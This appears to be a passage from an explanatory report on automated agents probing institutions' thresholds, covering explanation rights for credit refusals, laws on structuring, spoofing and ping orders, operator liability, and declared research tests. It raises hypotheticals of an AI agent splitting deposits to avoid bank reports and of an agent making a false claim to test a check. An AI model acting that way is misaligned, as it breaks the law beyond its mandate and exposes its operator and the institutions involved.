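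### When the law requires reasons

Lenders can't keep their rules entirely secret. In the US, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant they have a right to them. Under the regulation, as quoted by BankersOnline, a site for bank compliance staff, it isn't enough to cite "internal standards or policies" or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

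The required reasons can still be brief. According to the CFPB, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. One accepted way to choose the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed.

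Such a notice shows an agent which check the application failed, much as coverage information guides a fuzzer. It doesn't reveal the threshold, so the agent would still have to search for that. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew two circulars on these notices in May 2025, one about complex algorithms. The regulation still requires creditors to give reasons.

European law can require a more revealing answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

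The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The full judgment adds that the national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

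Telling refused applicants what would have changed the decision also gives testers the information they are looking for. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that another €200 of monthly income would have been enough. If the shortfall could have been anything up to €2,000, a tester would have needed eight applications to find it to within €10, halving the range each time. Applicants can use the figure to set a goal or to decide how much to exaggerate their income. The lender can guard against exaggeration by checking payslips, which protects it better than withholding the figure.

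A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The right belongs to individuals affected by automated decisions about them, so the furniture maker couldn't use it to demand the bolt supplier's limit.

### When is a test request wrong?

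No general law forbids sending an institution a request to see how it responds, but several laws cover particular ways of doing so. These laws differ in what a prosecutor or regulator must show about intent.

| Law | Conduct | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| US law on false statements to the federal government | A false statement that could affect a decision | Knowing and wilful |
| US law on splitting cash transactions | Arranging transactions so that a bank doesn't report them | The purpose of evading the report |
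| US law on spoofing in futures and swaps markets | Placing a bid or offer to cancel it before it trades | Intent to cancel, not just recklessness |
| EU rules on market abuse | Small orders sent to find hidden orders | The purpose of finding them, as a possible sign of manipulation |

If a charity's agent describes a foreign trip as a domestic one to see whether the claim passes, its wish to learn doesn't excuse the false statement. Testing how the institution responds to a full page of true justification instead of one line doesn't raise this problem.

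An institution can publish a threshold and still discourage people from exploiting it, as the law on splitting transactions does. The $10,000 reporting limit is public, but splitting a transaction to stay below it and avoid a report is illegal. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove the defendant knew this was illegal. Congress then removed that requirement, according to the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, so intent to evade the report is now enough. A supplier could likewise publish its limit and include a term that forbids customers to split orders to avoid review.

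Spoofing requires a more specific intent. Under CFTC guidance (2013), the trader must have intended to cancel the bid or offer before it traded. Accidents, negligence and even recklessness don't count, nor does cancelling in good faith while trying to make a real trade. A single instance can be enough if the trader had the required intent. The small orders in Clark-Joseph's study traded immediately, so this definition doesn't cover them.

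The European rules come closer to describing a test request. The European Union (2021) lists "ping orders", small orders sent to find out what others have hidden, as an example of a practice that may indicate manipulation. It also lists "phishing", in which a trader uses orders to uncover other people's orders and then trades on the information. Phishing resembles what the eight traders did, although they traded in a US market years before these rules.

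Neither practice is automatically illegal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) says that such indicators don't necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) recognises that a trader may also have legitimate reasons that conform to accepted market practice.

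### Who is responsible for an agent's plan?

Laws that depend on purpose are hard to apply when an agent forms a plan that its operator never considered. Suppose a shop asks an agent to deposit its takings with as little paperwork as possible, and the agent works out that smaller deposits avoid reports. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to a "person" who acts with the purpose of evading those reports. The agent isn't a person, and the shop's owner may not have had that purpose. But an owner who reads the agent's notes and lets it continue will find it much harder to argue that they lacked that purpose.

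The case for holding operators responsible is that they choose the agent, benefit from what it learns and can inspect its memory. If ignorance of what the agent did excused them, they would have a reason not to inspect it. Holding operators responsible also gives institutions someone to recover their costs from, since they can't collect from software.

Operators can reply that they often can't predict or prevent an agent's plans. A small furniture maker can't examine how a developer trained a model, and strict liability might lead it to forbid its agent from varying orders even in harmless ways. The developer may be better able to prevent unwanted testing, especially if training encouraged it. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a report on AI agents in finance, lists among the most urgent questions whether consumers, merchants, financial institutions or developers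 are responsible for errors and disputes.

These arguments are easier to reconcile if the law separates compensation from punishment. An operator could owe the supplier the cost of handling test orders regardless of intent, and recover some of it from the developer if a fault in the model caused them. The law could punish only operators who ordered the testing, knew about it or recklessly ignored the risk.

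US futures law already uses recklessness as the standard for a related offence. Traders can break the rule on orderly trading at a market's close through reckless disregard, which the CFTC describes as conduct so far from ordinary care that the trader was almost certainly aware of it. An operator that let an agent trade at the close without limits might meet that standard without having planned anything. It could still escape a spoofing charge, which requires more than recklessness.

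### Allowing declared research tests

Outsiders sometimes need test requests to find out whether an institution applies its rules fairly. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, used them to expose bias in commercial moderation software. An institution might never look for such flaws in its own rules, or might not publish what it finds, so a ban on all probing would protect unfair rules along with useful ones.

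Institutions have reason to object to research tests, which take up staff time, delay real applicants and may require invented details. A company looking for loopholes could also claim its tests were research. But if researchers told the clerks which applications were tests, the clerks might treat those applications differently and spoil the results.

Researchers could instead declare a test in advance to a regulator or a senior official who doesn't decide the applications. The declaration would state how many requests they planned to send, what they would vary and when they would stop. It could also permit invented details, commit the researchers to paying the costs and require them to withdraw approved applications before any money changed hands. For example, a planning office that agreed to 20 test plans could keep a sealed list of them, stop the study if real applicants had to wait longer,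 and cancel any approvals at the end.
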